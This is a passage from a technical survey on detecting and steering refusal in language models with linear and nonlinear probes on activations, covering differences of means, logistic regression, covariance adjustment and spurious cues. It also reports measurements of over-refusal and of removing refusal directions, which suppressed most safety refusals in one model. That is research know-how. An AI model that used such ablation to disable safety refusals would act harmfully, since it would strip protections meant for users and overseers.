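The theorem has almost no bearing on detection, because a detector's accuracy depends on how widely the scores spread within each class, and the theorem never uses that spread. In the example at the start of this section, the class means project to points 2 apart. With a standard deviation of 0.8 within each class, the AUROC is 0.96, but with a standard deviation of 4 it falls to 0.64. The theorem applies equally to both cases. The same post also proves that any direction less than 90 degrees from $d$, including $d$ itself, can beat a constant guess given a suitable scale and offset, but this is a very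 weak guarantee. The post leaves as future work the question of why differences of means often read out concepts robustly on shifted data.

*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais et al., 2026) gives a result that does apply to detection, but under stronger assumptions. The paper assumes that the activations of both classes together form one elliptical cloud, and that a flat boundary perpendicular to one of the cloud's principal axes separates the classes perfectly. The difference of means is then perpendicular to the boundary, because each class is symmetric around that axis and the two means can differ only along it.

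The condition on the axis requires the boundary to line up with an axis, but not necessarily one along which activations vary a lot, which is why Bodin and colleagues call it mild. There is no obvious reason why the boundary for refusal should line up with any axis. If it doesn't, the difference of means tilts towards the directions in which activations vary most. A correction for within-class covariance is meant to remove this error.

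### Every average difference enters the direction

The method's simplicity has a cost, because it can't distinguish between the property a researcher wants and anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts. A follow-up post from EleutherAI makes this exact. If $z$ is 1 for refused prompts and 0 for answered ones, and a share $p$ of the prompts is refused, then for each coordinate $j$

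$$\text{Cov}(h_j, z) = p(1-p)\,d_j$$

Each coordinate of the difference of means is thus proportional to that coordinate's covariance with the label, whatever the reason for the covariance.

The earlier formula with one vector for harm and one for refusal extends to any number of properties. Suppose property $k$ adds a vector $v_k$ to the activation, and is present in a share $a_k$ of the refused prompts and $b_k$ of the answered ones. Then

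$$d = \sum_k (a_k - b_k)\,v_k$$

Subtracting one class mean from the other removes a property only if it is equally common in both classes. Any imbalance in prompt length, topic, grammatical form or the style of a particular dataset remains in the direction.

Arditi and colleagues print five random training instructions from each class. Three of the harmful ones ask for step-by-step instructions, a tutorial or a guide. None of the harmless ones does; they ask for things like a Memorial Day speech or the average number of hours people sleep. Ten prompts are too few to estimate the imbalance in the full data, but if the full data had the same imbalance, "asks for a tutorial" would enter the direction with a weight of 0.6. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of their directions is unclear and that "refusal direction" is a functional label for something that could represent harm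 or danger.

The obvious remedy is balanced data, and another result from Bodin and colleagues helps explain why. They consider classes that include some examples from outside the intended source, which shift each class's mean. The error in the direction is the difference between the two shifts, so the shifts cancel if both classes contain the same share of outside prompts with the same average shift. If harmful prompts come from one collection and harmless prompts from another, as with AdvBench and Alpaca, the direction includes the whole difference between the collections.

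Bodin and colleagues also tested how much the choice of data matters. They computed a direction from each of seven safety datasets, using 128 examples to refuse and 128 to answer, with activations taken at the last prompt token and the input of layer 16. The labels came from the model answers supplied with the datasets, so they reflect what a model should refuse rather than what the two tested models did refuse. They tested each direction by steering the models with it and measured "steerability", the share of prompts whose response switched to the intended one (from refusing to answering or the reverse) at one or more of the strengths they tried, averaged over harmful and harmless benchmarks.

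| Source of the contrast data | In Tülu's training data? | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| HH-RLHF | no | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| WildJailbreak | yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | no | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| CoCoNot, rows left out of training | no | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| CoCoNot, rows used in training | yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Do-Not-Answer | no | 0.730 | 0.667 |

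The method, layer and number of examples are the same in every row, so the differences come from the data. The gap between the best and worst datasets is 0.26 for Tülu and 0.29 for Llama, which is large enough to reverse many comparisons between methods if each method used a different dataset.

The table only weakly supports Bodin and colleagues' conclusion that a model's own fine-tuning data give stronger steering than external data. HH-RLHF, which Tülu's fine-tuning didn't include, comes second. The two CoCoNot rows come closest to a controlled comparison, since they share a source and Tülu trained on only one of them. Their results for Tülu are practically equal. The datasets also rank in nearly the same order for Llama, although Bodin and colleagues know of no overlap between them and Llama's training data. A property of the datasets themselves, such as how cleanly they contrast the two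 classes, would explain the pattern at least as well. These results are also about steering, and a dataset that gives a good steering direction may not give the best detector.

### A few very large coordinates

In some language models, a few coordinates in the residual stream take values far larger than the rest. The difference of means weights all coordinates equally, so a small relative change in one of these large coordinates can outweigh consistent changes in thousands of others.

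Suppose a hypothetical model has 2,048 coordinates. In 2,047 of them, the class means differ by 0.05 and activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The remaining coordinate has values around 300, with a standard deviation of 15, and its class means differ by 3, or 1% of its size. It accounts for 64% of the squared length of $d$, and it adds so much noise to the score that the AUROC is only about 0.59. Dropping it raises the AUROC to about 0.95.

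Goel and colleagues guard against this problem by masking the five coordinates with the largest average absolute value at each layer. They leave these coordinates out both when they compute the direction and when they project new activations onto it, but the model still uses all its coordinates when it writes a reply. Their AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on held-out instructions all come from masked activations, so they don't measure how much the mask contributed. The choice of five is also arbitrary, and masking would make the detector less accurate if one of the large coordinates carried much of the refusal signal. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing the means is a gentler alternative, because it reduces the influence of noisy coordinates without discarding them.

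Large values that are the same in both classes are much less of a problem. Siu and colleagues found that harmful and harmless activations in Gemma-2-27B have an unusually high cosine similarity, and suggested that this could make a good refusal direction very hard to extract. A few huge coordinates shared by all prompts would produce this similarity, but subtracting the class means cancels whatever they have in common. The cosine similarity between the classes is therefore a poor guide to whether a difference of means will work, which depends on the gap between the projected means relative to the spread of the scores around them.

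## Logistic regression and why it finds a different direction

The difference of means depends only on the centre of each class. Logistic regression also depends on where the individual prompts lie around those centres, so it usually finds a different direction.

### The loss and its penalty

Let $z_i$ be 1 if the model refused training prompt $i$ and 0 if it answered. A logistic-regression probe computes a score $s_i = w \cdot h_i + b$ from the prompt's activation and turns it into a probability of refusal:

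$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_i}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 3 gives 0.95. Training looks for the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[z_i \log p_i + (1 - z_i)\log(1 - p_i)\big] + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the logistic loss, which is low when the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities. A refused prompt with a score of 3 adds 0.05 to the sum, while one with a score of −1 adds 1.31. The second term penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength $\gamma$. Training changes only $w$ and $b$, and the language model's weights stay fixed.

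Suppose that the classes are equally common and training starts with $w$ and $b$ at zero. Each step of gradient descent moves $w$ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Leaving the penalty aside, this direction is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i - p_i)\,h_i$$

At the start, every $p_i$ is 0.5 and the sum equals $d/4$, so the first step is exactly along the difference of means $d$. Later steps aren't, because the probabilities have changed. A refused prompt that the probe gives a probability of 0.95 has a weight of 0.05 in the sum, while one at 0.4 has a weight of 0.6, 12 times as much. The prompts that the probe gets wrong or barely right therefore have the most influence on the next step.

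A strong penalty keeps the weights small, so all the probabilities stay near 0.5 and the final direction stays close to $d$.

### Dividing by the spread within each class

We can work out the direction an unpenalised probe converges to if each class's activations are normally distributed and both classes have the same within-class covariance matrix $S$. This matrix describes how much the activations vary around their class mean in every direction.

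Along any direction $w$, the mean scores of the two classes differ by $w \cdot d$, and the scores within a class have variance $w^\top S w$. The separation of the classes, in standard deviations, is

$$d' = \frac{w \cdot d}{\sqrt{w^\top S w}}$$

($d'$, pronounced "d-prime", is a number, while $d$ is a vector.) The score of a random refused prompt minus that of a random answered one has mean $w \cdot d$ and variance $2w^\top S w$. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

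$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The best direction is therefore the one with the largest $d'$.

To find it, we can rescale the space so that activations vary equally in all directions, by multiplying each one by $S^{-1/2}$. The class means now differ by $S^{-1/2}d$. Since the spread is the same everywhere, the best direction in the rescaled space is simply this difference of means. Translating it back to the original space multiplies it by $S^{-1/2}$ again, which gives

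$$w = S^{-1}d$$

This is the Fisher discriminant. If the coordinates vary independently, it just divides each coordinate of $d$ by that coordinate's variance.

Logistic regression leads to the same direction. If the activations in each class are normally distributed with the same covariance, the quadratic terms cancel in the ratio of the two densities, and the log-odds of refusal are $d^\top S^{-1}h$ plus a constant. A logistic-regression probe models the log-odds as $w \cdot h + b$, so with unlimited data and no penalty it learns $w = S^{-1}d$.

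Real activations fit these assumptions only roughly. In Kazei's data for Qwen3-1.7B, the lengths of the activations had a standard deviation of 89 for refusals and 184 for wrong answers, so the two classes don't have the same covariance. $S^{-1}d$ therefore only approximates the direction logistic regression finds.

We can also correct for only part of the covariance:

$$w_\lambda = (S + \lambda I)^{-1}d$$

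Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number. For a direction in which activations vary independently of all the others, with variance $e$, the formula multiplies the part of $d$ along that direction by $1/(e + \lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is tiny, this factor is nearly $1/e$, the full correction that the Fisher discriminant applies. If $\lambda$ is much larger than every variance, the factor is about $1/\lambda$ everywhere, so the result points nearly along $d$. Changing $\lambda$ therefore produces a family of covariance-adjusted directions that runs from the Fisher discriminant to the difference of means.

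### Fewer prompts than coordinates

The covariance matrix of 2,048 coordinates has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and researchers often have only a few hundred prompts to estimate it from. With 128 prompts per class, the estimated within-class variance is exactly zero in at least 1,794 directions. The estimated matrix then has no inverse, so the Fisher discriminant, which uses that inverse, can't be computed.

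The family still has a limit as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that this limit is the part of $d$ that lies in the directions with no measured variance. Along it, all the refused training prompts have one score and all the answered ones have another. The separation looks perfect only because the sample was too small to show how activations vary in those directions.

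Logistic regression has a similar problem. As in the earlier example with random labels, a flat boundary can almost always separate 256 prompts in 2,048 dimensions. Once it does, multiplying all the weights by a constant greater than one always lowers the logistic loss, so without a penalty there is no best set of weights. As training goes on, the weights keep growing while their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin boundary, the separating boundary farthest from the nearest training prompts.

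The maximum-margin boundary depends only on the training prompts nearest to it, so a few unusual or mislabeled prompts among them can change it a lot. When coordinates greatly outnumber prompts, every training prompt may be equally near the boundary. The maximum-margin direction is then the same as the limit of the covariance-adjusted family.

Having more prompts than coordinates doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the true Fisher discriminant has a $d'$ of 2.83 and therefore an AUROC of 0.98. A standard approximation for normal data gives the $d'$ of an unpenalised estimate from $n$ prompts, half in each class, with $m$ coordinates:

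$$d'_{\text{estimated}} \approx \frac{(d'_{\text{true}})^2\sqrt{1 - m/n}}{\sqrt{(d'_{\text{true}})^2 + 4m/n}}$$

With 4,096 prompts and 2,048 coordinates, this is about 1.79, which gives an AUROC of only 0.90. If the activations varied equally in all directions, the difference of means from the same prompts would have an AUROC of 0.96, because it doesn't use any data to estimate a covariance.

The penalty lets the probe use some of the covariance information without relying on it fully. When the classes are equally common and the scores stay fairly small, a logistic-regression probe with penalty $\gamma$ points roughly along $w_\lambda$ with $\lambda = 4\gamma$. This follows from replacing the curve for $p_i$ with a straight line. Changing the penalty therefore moves the probe's direction from one end of the family $w_\lambda$ towards the other.

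The effect of a given penalty depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate. In the layers they studied, $\tau$ is about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. In scikit-learn, the penalty is set through an inverse strength $C$, with $\gamma = 1/(Cn)$. With 256 prompts and the default $C = 1$, $\lambda$ is about 0.016, which is 1.6 times the average variance in Llama but only a few millionths of it in Gemma. Researchers who use the default on both models are therefore comparing a substantially penalised probe with a practically unpenalised one.

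Kazei avoids this by rescaling every coordinate to a variance of one. The pipeline then keeps only the first 16 principal components, the directions in which the rescaled activations vary most, and fits a logistic regression with $C = 1$ to those 16 numbers. The 549 prompts are plenty to fit 16 weights. The probe can't use a signal in any direction that the pipeline discards, but this seems to have little effect on accuracy here, since the best accuracy on each task changed by at most about five percentage points when the number of components ranged from 4 to 64.

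Sadeghi and Becker tested the family on two other concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three models. They tried 13 values of $\lambda$ from $0.001\tau$ to $1{,}000\tau$, and the difference of means itself. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best detector had $\lambda$ between about $0.3\tau$ and $3\tau$. The best AUROCs were 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. (For steering, directions closer to the difference of means did better.)

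This is a large advantage for covariance adjustment, but the held-out texts came from the same datasets as the training texts. The advantage may be smaller for refusal, since Goel and colleagues' differences of means already separated held-out instructions almost perfectly. The best $\lambda$ also depends on the texts. When Sadeghi and Becker shortened the sentiment texts to 24 words plus a fixed ending, the best value for Llama rose to $32\tau$.

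### A filter and a pattern

The two methods are also suited to different questions. This distinction comes from brain imaging, where researchers often assumed that a classifier's largest weights marked the brain regions involved in a task. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows why this assumption can be wrong.

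Their simplest example has two measurement channels. The first contains the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as a heartbeat, and the second contains only the disturbance. Suppose the signal is 1 in one condition and 0 in the other. A measurement of $(8, 7)$ then contains the signal, while $(9, 9)$ doesn't, although its first channel is higher. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are $(1, -1)$. The second channel's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, even though the second channel contains no signal.

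Haufe and colleagues call the weights $(1, -1)$ a filter, because they extract the signal from the measurements. The signal's pattern, $(1, 0)$, describes how the measurements change when the signal is present. A good filter has to respond to the signal and cancel whatever else varies, so it generally differs from the pattern.

In another of their examples, the class means differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best filter is proportional to $(1, 2)$, which gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The filter's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

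A filter $w$ can be converted into a pattern $a$ if we know the covariance $\Sigma_h$ of all the activations, with both classes taken together:

$$a \propto \Sigma_h w$$

For the Fisher discriminant, the result is the difference of means. To see why, let $q$ be the share of prompts that the model refuses. Then $\Sigma_h = S + q(1-q)\,dd^\top$, and

$$\Sigma_h S^{-1}d = \big(1 + q(1-q)\,d^\top S^{-1}d\big)\,d$$

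The bracketed term is a number, so the result points along $d$. The difference of means estimates the pattern that separates the classes, while logistic regression learns a filter for detecting it. The two can point in quite different directions even when both are good estimates.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) sketches the same effect for true and false statements. Truth shifts activations along one direction, and a feature unrelated to truth shifts them along another that isn't perpendicular to the first. The two classes form long, parallel clouds. The line between their centres follows the truth direction. The boundary that separates them best runs along the clouds, so the direction perpendicular to it is tilted away from the truth direction. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) describes this as a shearing of the data.

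For example, if refusal moves activations along $(1, 0)$ and request length moves them along $(1, 1)$, the best filter is $(1, -1)$, because length then has no effect on the score. These two directions are the same as the signal and disturbance in the two-channel example.

Marks and Tegmark present the lean as a weakness of logistic regression. It is a weakness for a researcher who wants to know how the model represents truth, but it helps detection as long as the second feature varies in the same way in the test data as in the training data. Their own method reflects this, since they correct the difference of means for covariance on held-out statements from the training dataset but use it uncorrected on other datasets.

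The sketch assumes the second feature is unrelated to the label. If the feature is a spurious cue, it also shifts the class means, so the difference of means reflects both refusal and the cue.

### A noisy cue and a quiet cue

Two invented examples show how spurious cues affect each method. In both, an activation has two coordinates that vary independently within each class. The first coordinate carries the refusal signal and the second carries a spurious cue. The first has class means 2 apart and a variance of 1, so by itself it gives a $d'$ of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92.

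In case A, the cue is noisy. It could be a broad property such as the topic of the request, which differs between the classes on average but also varies a lot within each. The class means are 2 apart here too, but the variance is 25:

$$d = (2, 2) \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The difference of means gives both coordinates the same weight. Its $d'$ is $(2 + 2)/\sqrt{1 + 25} = 0.78$, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.71, much worse than the refusal signal alone. The fully adjusted direction, $(2/1, 2/25) = (2, 0.08)$, gives the cue almost no weight and has an AUROC of 0.93.

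In case B, the cue is quiet. It might be a small formatting habit that one prompt collection follows very consistently, such as ending every request with a full stop. The class means are only 0.4 apart, but the variance is 0.04:

$$d = (2, 0.4) \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}$$

The difference of means gives the cue one fifth of the refusal signal's weight and scores 0.93. The fully adjusted direction, $(2/1, 0.4/0.04) = (2, 10)$, gives the cue five times the signal's weight and scores 0.98.

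The results change on shifted data. The cue may disappear, so that its coordinate varies as before but has the same average in both classes. It may also reverse, so that it goes with answered prompts instead of refused ones. The table gives the AUROC in each situation for each direction, including a partly adjusted one with $\lambda = 1$. Each direction is scaled so that the refusal signal has a weight of 1.

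| Case and detector | Direction | Cue as in training | Cue absent | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: difference of means | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| A: partly adjusted | (1, 0.08) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| A: fully adjusted | (1, 0.04) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| B: difference of means | (1, 0.2) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| B: partly adjusted | (1, 0.38) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| B: fully adjusted | (1, 5) | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

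The difference of means overfits to cues with a large average difference between the classes, even if they are noisy, while the adjusted direction overfits to cues that are very consistent within each class, even if they are small. Which method does better on shifted data therefore depends on the cues in the training prompts.

A researcher is more likely to notice the problem in case A, where the difference of means scores only 0.71 on held-out prompts from the training source. In case B, the fully adjusted direction has the best score on those prompts and by far the worst when the cue reverses. A researcher who chooses $\lambda$ by held-out AUROC, as is common, will therefore choose the detector that depends most on the cue.

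Partial adjustment works well in both cases. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula still reduces the weight of a coordinate with a variance of 25, but it can't give the quiet cue more than about twice the emphasis of the refusal signal, relative to their mean differences. This depends on the cue being much noisier or much quieter than the signal. If the cue's means were also 2 apart and its variance also 1, every value of $\lambda$ would give the direction $(1, 1)$, and every detector would fall to 0.50 when the cue reversed. Only better training data would help then. (Real prompt sets contain several cues of this sort.)

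### Measured disagreement for refusal

Kazei computed the difference-of-means and logistic-regression directions from Qwen3-1.7B's last-layer activations, using questions that the model refused and questions that it answered wrongly. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.46, which is an angle of about 63 degrees. For questions about recent events alone, the similarity was 0.36. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.02, so Kazei's two directions are clearly related but far from the same.

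Covariance adjustment reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot, so in theory the probe should have a smaller share of its length in those directions than the difference of means does. Kazei measured this for the plane of the top two principal components, where the wrong answers also spread most widely. The projection onto this plane has 96% of the full vector's length for the difference of means and 47% for the probe.

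Kazei passed each direction through the model's output layer to see which words it promotes. The probe's top ten tokens were the versions of "as" mentioned earlier, and the next was "there", the second most common opening of the model's refusals. The top token for the difference of means was also "as", but none of its other top-ten tokens were in the probe's top ten. They included words such as "current", "currently" and "present", which dominated within the questions about recent events. As a control, Kazei passed the plain average of the refused activations through the output layer. It promoted only generic sentence openings such as "The" and "In".

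Kazei concludes that the difference of means picks up topic and how current the question is, while the probe concentrates on the style and opening words of a refusal. That looks like case A, with how current the question is as the noisy cue. But the vocabulary became more prominent when all the questions were recent, and it should have faded if it came only from comparing recent questions with older ones. The model may represent some recent questions as more current than others and refuse those more often. Being current would then be part of what leads to refusal, rather than a spurious cue.

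Haufe and colleagues' distinction also limits what the word lists can show. A probe's weights form a filter, so the "current" vocabulary could be missing because that property is too noisy to help the probe, even if refused questions have it. The difference of means better shows how the two groups of activations differ, while the probe better shows what separates individual prompts.

The comparison covers one layer of one small model, and only refusals of questions the model can't answer. Kazei did not test whether this direction is the same as the one for harmful requests.

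Two probes can also differ more from each other than a probe differs from the difference of means. Kazei fitted one probe to all 549 questions and another to the 393 about recent events, which included every refusal. The cosine similarity between them was only 0.33, lower than between the first probe and the difference of means. Probes from before and after the model's final rescaling step were equally accurate, but their cosine similarity was only 0.49. When many directions separate the classes about equally well, small changes in the data or the processing can produce a very different direction. A low cosine similarity between two detectors is therefore weak evidence that they detect different mechanisms.

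In an informal experiment on refusals of harmful requests, posted on a forum, cosine similarities between difference-of-means directions and probe directions were as low as 0.3. Probes trained from different random seeds also pointed in different directions. A penalised logistic loss has only one minimum, so probes that reached it would all point in the same direction. A likely explanation is that the probes were trained without a penalty, on fewer prompts than the activations have coordinates. Each step of gradient descent then adds a weighted sum of the training activations to the weights, so any part of the random starting weights outside the span of those activations stays in the final direction. A penalty would remove that part by shrinking it towards zero, since the training data have no effect on it.

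## Nonlinear probes and detectors with several directions

The difference of means and logistic regression both reduce an activation to its position along a single direction. This works if refused prompts lie further along some direction than answered ones, but it fails if some refused prompts lie on one side of the answered ones and some on the other.

### When no single direction works

Suppose activations vary along one axis. Answered prompts cluster around 0, while half of the refused prompts cluster around +2 and the other half around −2, perhaps because the model refuses for two unrelated reasons. Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5.

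Both class means are 0, so their difference is zero and gives no direction. With equally common classes, logistic regression has its lowest loss at a weight of zero, which gives every prompt a probability of 0.5. Any linear score with a nonzero weight ranks half of the refusals above nearly all the answered prompts and the other half below them, so its AUROC is 0.5. Flagging every prompt whose distance from 0 is above 1 catches 97.7% of the refusals and wrongly flags 4.6% of the answered prompts. Using distance from 0 as the score gives an AUROC of 0.995.

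The linear score contains some information even here, where its AUROC is 0.5. A threshold of +1 catches 49% of the refusals with 2% false alarms, because it picks out one of the two clusters almost perfectly. A plot of the scores in each class would show this.

The same reasoning extends to any number of clusters. Let $c_1, \dots, c_k$ be the centres of the refusal clusters, measured from the centre of the answered prompts. A direction $w$ on which every refusal cluster scores above the answered average must satisfy $w \cdot c_j > 0$ for all $j$. Such a direction exists unless some weighted average of the centres is zero:

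$$\sum_j a_j c_j = 0 \qquad \text{with } a_j \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_j a_j = 1$$

Equal weights give zero for centres at +2 and −2, but no weights give zero for centres at $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$. The single direction $(1, 1)$ detects both of the latter clusters, although they lie at right angles to each other. A linear detector can therefore work well even when a model has several refusal directions. In thousands of dimensions, a handful of unrelated clusters will rarely surround the answered prompts. The condition only concerns averages, so a cluster that scores only slightly above the answered prompts will still produce many misses.

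### Three detectors for curved or broken boundaries

A network with one hidden layer combines $m$ linear scores after setting their negative values to zero:

$$s = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot h + c_i)$$

Two hidden units are enough for the example, since $\max(0, x - 1) + \max(0, -x - 1)$ is positive exactly when $x$ is more than 1 away from 0. Researchers usually fit all the weights together by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The loss can have many local minima, so different random starting weights can lead to different probes.

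*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), an evaluation of malicious-prompt classifiers, trains a probe with 512 hidden units for 20 passes over the data. Dropout switches off a random 10% of the units at each training step so that the probe can't rely on just a few of them. Such precautions matter because a network this size can in principle fit any labelling of hundreds of thousands of prompts, even a random one.

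A polynomial probe adds products of coordinates to the linear score. A weight for every pair of coordinates would mean about 16.8 million weights for Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, avoid this by projecting the activation onto a limited number of learned directions and raising the results to a power:

$$s = w_0 + w \cdot h + \sum_{k=2}^{N} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_{kr}\,(u_{kr} \cdot h)^k$$

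In the example, one squared term is enough, because $x^2 - 1$ is positive on the correct side of the boundary. Oldfield and colleagues train the linear part of the probe first and freeze it, then fit the squared terms, freeze those, and continue with higher powers. Stopping after the linear part gives an ordinary linear probe.

Adding a stage never has to raise the training loss, because setting its $\lambda$ values to zero recovers the previous stage, but it can raise the loss on new prompts. Higher powers also magnify outliers, so a few unusual prompts can dominate the fit. A projection ten times its usual size counts 100 times as much in a squared term and 1,000 times as much in a cubed one.

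The stages can also save compute. Oldfield and colleagues let the detector stop as soon as its predicted probability is far enough from 0.5, so that only ambiguous prompts reach the higher powers. The higher powers therefore can't correct a prompt that the linear part misclassifies with high confidence, which is a likely kind of error on data that differs from the training data.

The third option is a bank of linear directions, which takes the highest of several linear scores:

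$$s = \max_j\,(w_j \cdot h + b_j)$$

A researcher can fit each direction to one kind of refusal, using the same answered prompts every time. In the example, the scores $x$ and $-x$ with a threshold of 1 reproduce the distance rule. Fitting a bank of directions requires labels for the kinds of refusal, or clustering to find them, and each direction uses only some of the refused prompts.

Adding directions also raises the false-alarm rate. If 11 directions each flag 1% of answered prompts independently, together they flag about 10.5% of those prompts. Keeping the total at 1% would require a rate of about 0.09% per direction, and measuring a rate that low takes thousands of answered prompts.

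The table compares the number of weights for activations with 4,096 coordinates. The 64 squared terms are an arbitrary choice.

| Detector | Weights | Score that solves the example |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4,097 | none |
| Bank of 11 directions | 45,067 | max(x, −x) − 1 |
| Polynomial with 64 squared terms | 266,305 | x² − 1 |
| Network with 512 hidden units | 2,098,177 | max(0, x − 1) + max(0, −x − 1) |

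### Eleven categories of refusal

Whether detecting refusal requires any of these detectors depends on where different kinds of refusal lie in the model's activations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate difference-of-means direction for each of 11 categories. Six concern safety and content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four contain requests that a model can't properly fulfil, because they are incomplete, have no determinate answer, require abilities the model lacks or treat it as a human. The last category comes from XSTest. Each direction used 32 refused and 32 answered prompts, and the answered prompts came from the same pool for every category except XSTest.

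In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It ranged from −0.06, for incomplete requests and XSTest, to 0.92, for hate speech and crimes. The safety categories resembled one another more than they resembled the requests that can't be fulfilled. Different samples from one category gave directions with an average similarity of at least 0.96, so small samples don't explain the differences. (Some categories had only about 50 refused prompts, so their samples overlapped and this figure is somewhat too high.)

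A cosine similarity of around 0.5 is weak evidence for either a shared refusal signal or separate ones. Suppose the mean for answered prompts and the means for two categories of refused prompts are equally far from one another. They form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from the answered mean to the two refused means are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Two categories with nothing in common could produce this result because both are compared with the same answered prompts.

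Almost all the similarities are positive, which matters more for detection. If we scale the 11 directions to length one and average them, the published similarities imply that the result has a cosine similarity of at least 0.57 with each direction. A single direction therefore puts every refused mean above the answered mean, at least for the ten categories that share a pool of answered prompts. In the two-cluster example, by contrast, the refused prompts lie on opposite sides. A bank of directions might still detect some categories better, because the means don't show how much the scores overlap.

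Refusals of harmless requests may be harder to detect this way. Joad and colleagues also compared harmless requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual one, which runs from answered harmless requests to refused harmful ones. (The XSTest category doesn't isolate over-refusal, although the paper names it that, because its refused side consists of unsafe prompts.)

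In the earlier model with a harm vector $H$ and a refusal vector $R$, the usual direction is $H + R$ and the over-refusal direction is $R$. If $H$ and $R$ are at right angles, a cosine similarity of 0.10 between the two directions means that $H$ is about ten times as long as $R$, so the usual direction would mostly measure harm. The estimate is rough because harmless requests that a model refuses also tend to contain alarming words, and because the over-refusal direction was less stable across samples.

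Joad and colleagues then steered the models with each direction, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they added. They conclude that the directions act as a single control knob for refusal. But any directions that make a model refuse almost everything will have similar refusal rates at that strength, even if they differ in other ways.

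At a strength of 30 instead of 100, the share of harmless prompts refused (the over-refusal rate) ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction. The directions look more alike when compared at the same over-refusal rate. The direction for requests that treat the model as human reached 66% over-refusal at a strength of 60, and the direction for crimes reached it at 30. At those strengths, Gemma refused 100% of the harmful prompts with the first direction and 98% with the second. The data therefore support the claim that the directions have a similar trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals, but not that their effects are equally strong.

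The baseline for the low-strength results is puzzling. According to the paper, unsteered Gemma refuses half of the harmless prompts in this test, yet adding a refusal direction at a strength of 10 appears to lower that share to between 20% and 29%. The baseline affects the size of the steering effect but not the comparison between directions.

The directions also change the reasons the model gives for refusing. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as human, all of its refusals of 25 harmful prompts cited its limits as an AI. With the WildGuardMix safety direction, all of its refusals cited harm or ethics. The contrast was weaker in Llama-3-8B, where harm was the most common reason with both directions.

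No single component seems to account for all refusals. With a safety-derived direction removed, Gemma refused at most 6% of the prompts it had previously refused in the hate speech, crime, inappropriate-topic and advice categories. It still refused 34% to 45% in the four categories of requests that can't be fulfilled. Joad and colleagues also found that the categories share many SAE features, which could explain why different directions have similar steering effects.

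### How many dimensions steering needs

Steering with one direction at a time can't show whether several directions together would give more control. Wang, Miehling and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026). They call a behaviour $t$-dimensionally steerable if control improves until the number of directions reaches $t$ and then levels off. Adding the directions has to produce the behaviour and removing them has to suppress it, and a response counts as a success only if it stays coherent.

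One study tested one, two, three and five directions, extracted from 200 contrast pairs with three methods. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough, and adding more made little difference. Several of the methods gave directions that worked, so the model seems to have more than one usable refusal direction.

Removing five directions wasn't enough to stop refusals that follow an instruction to refuse everything. In Llama, these refusals persisted. In Qwen, the removal changed the model's behaviour but also made many replies incoherent. Removing the directions for harmful requests had little effect on these refusals.

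Wang, Miehling and colleagues conclude that instructed refusal has a richer geometry, but their comparison changes both the kind of refusal and the position where activations are read. They read activations at the end of the prompt for harmful requests, but at the end of the finished response for instructed refusals. By then the model has already written its refusal, so the signal that led to it may no longer be prominent.

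Removing five poorly chosen directions would also fail if the behaviour depended on just one other direction. In Llama, adding more than three directions had little further effect, and removing directions never worked. These results are at least as consistent with the directions missing the mechanism as with the mechanism having more than five dimensions.

The results do not show how many directions a detector needs. An instruction to refuse everything is probably easy to detect from the prompt alone.

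### Whether flexibility pays

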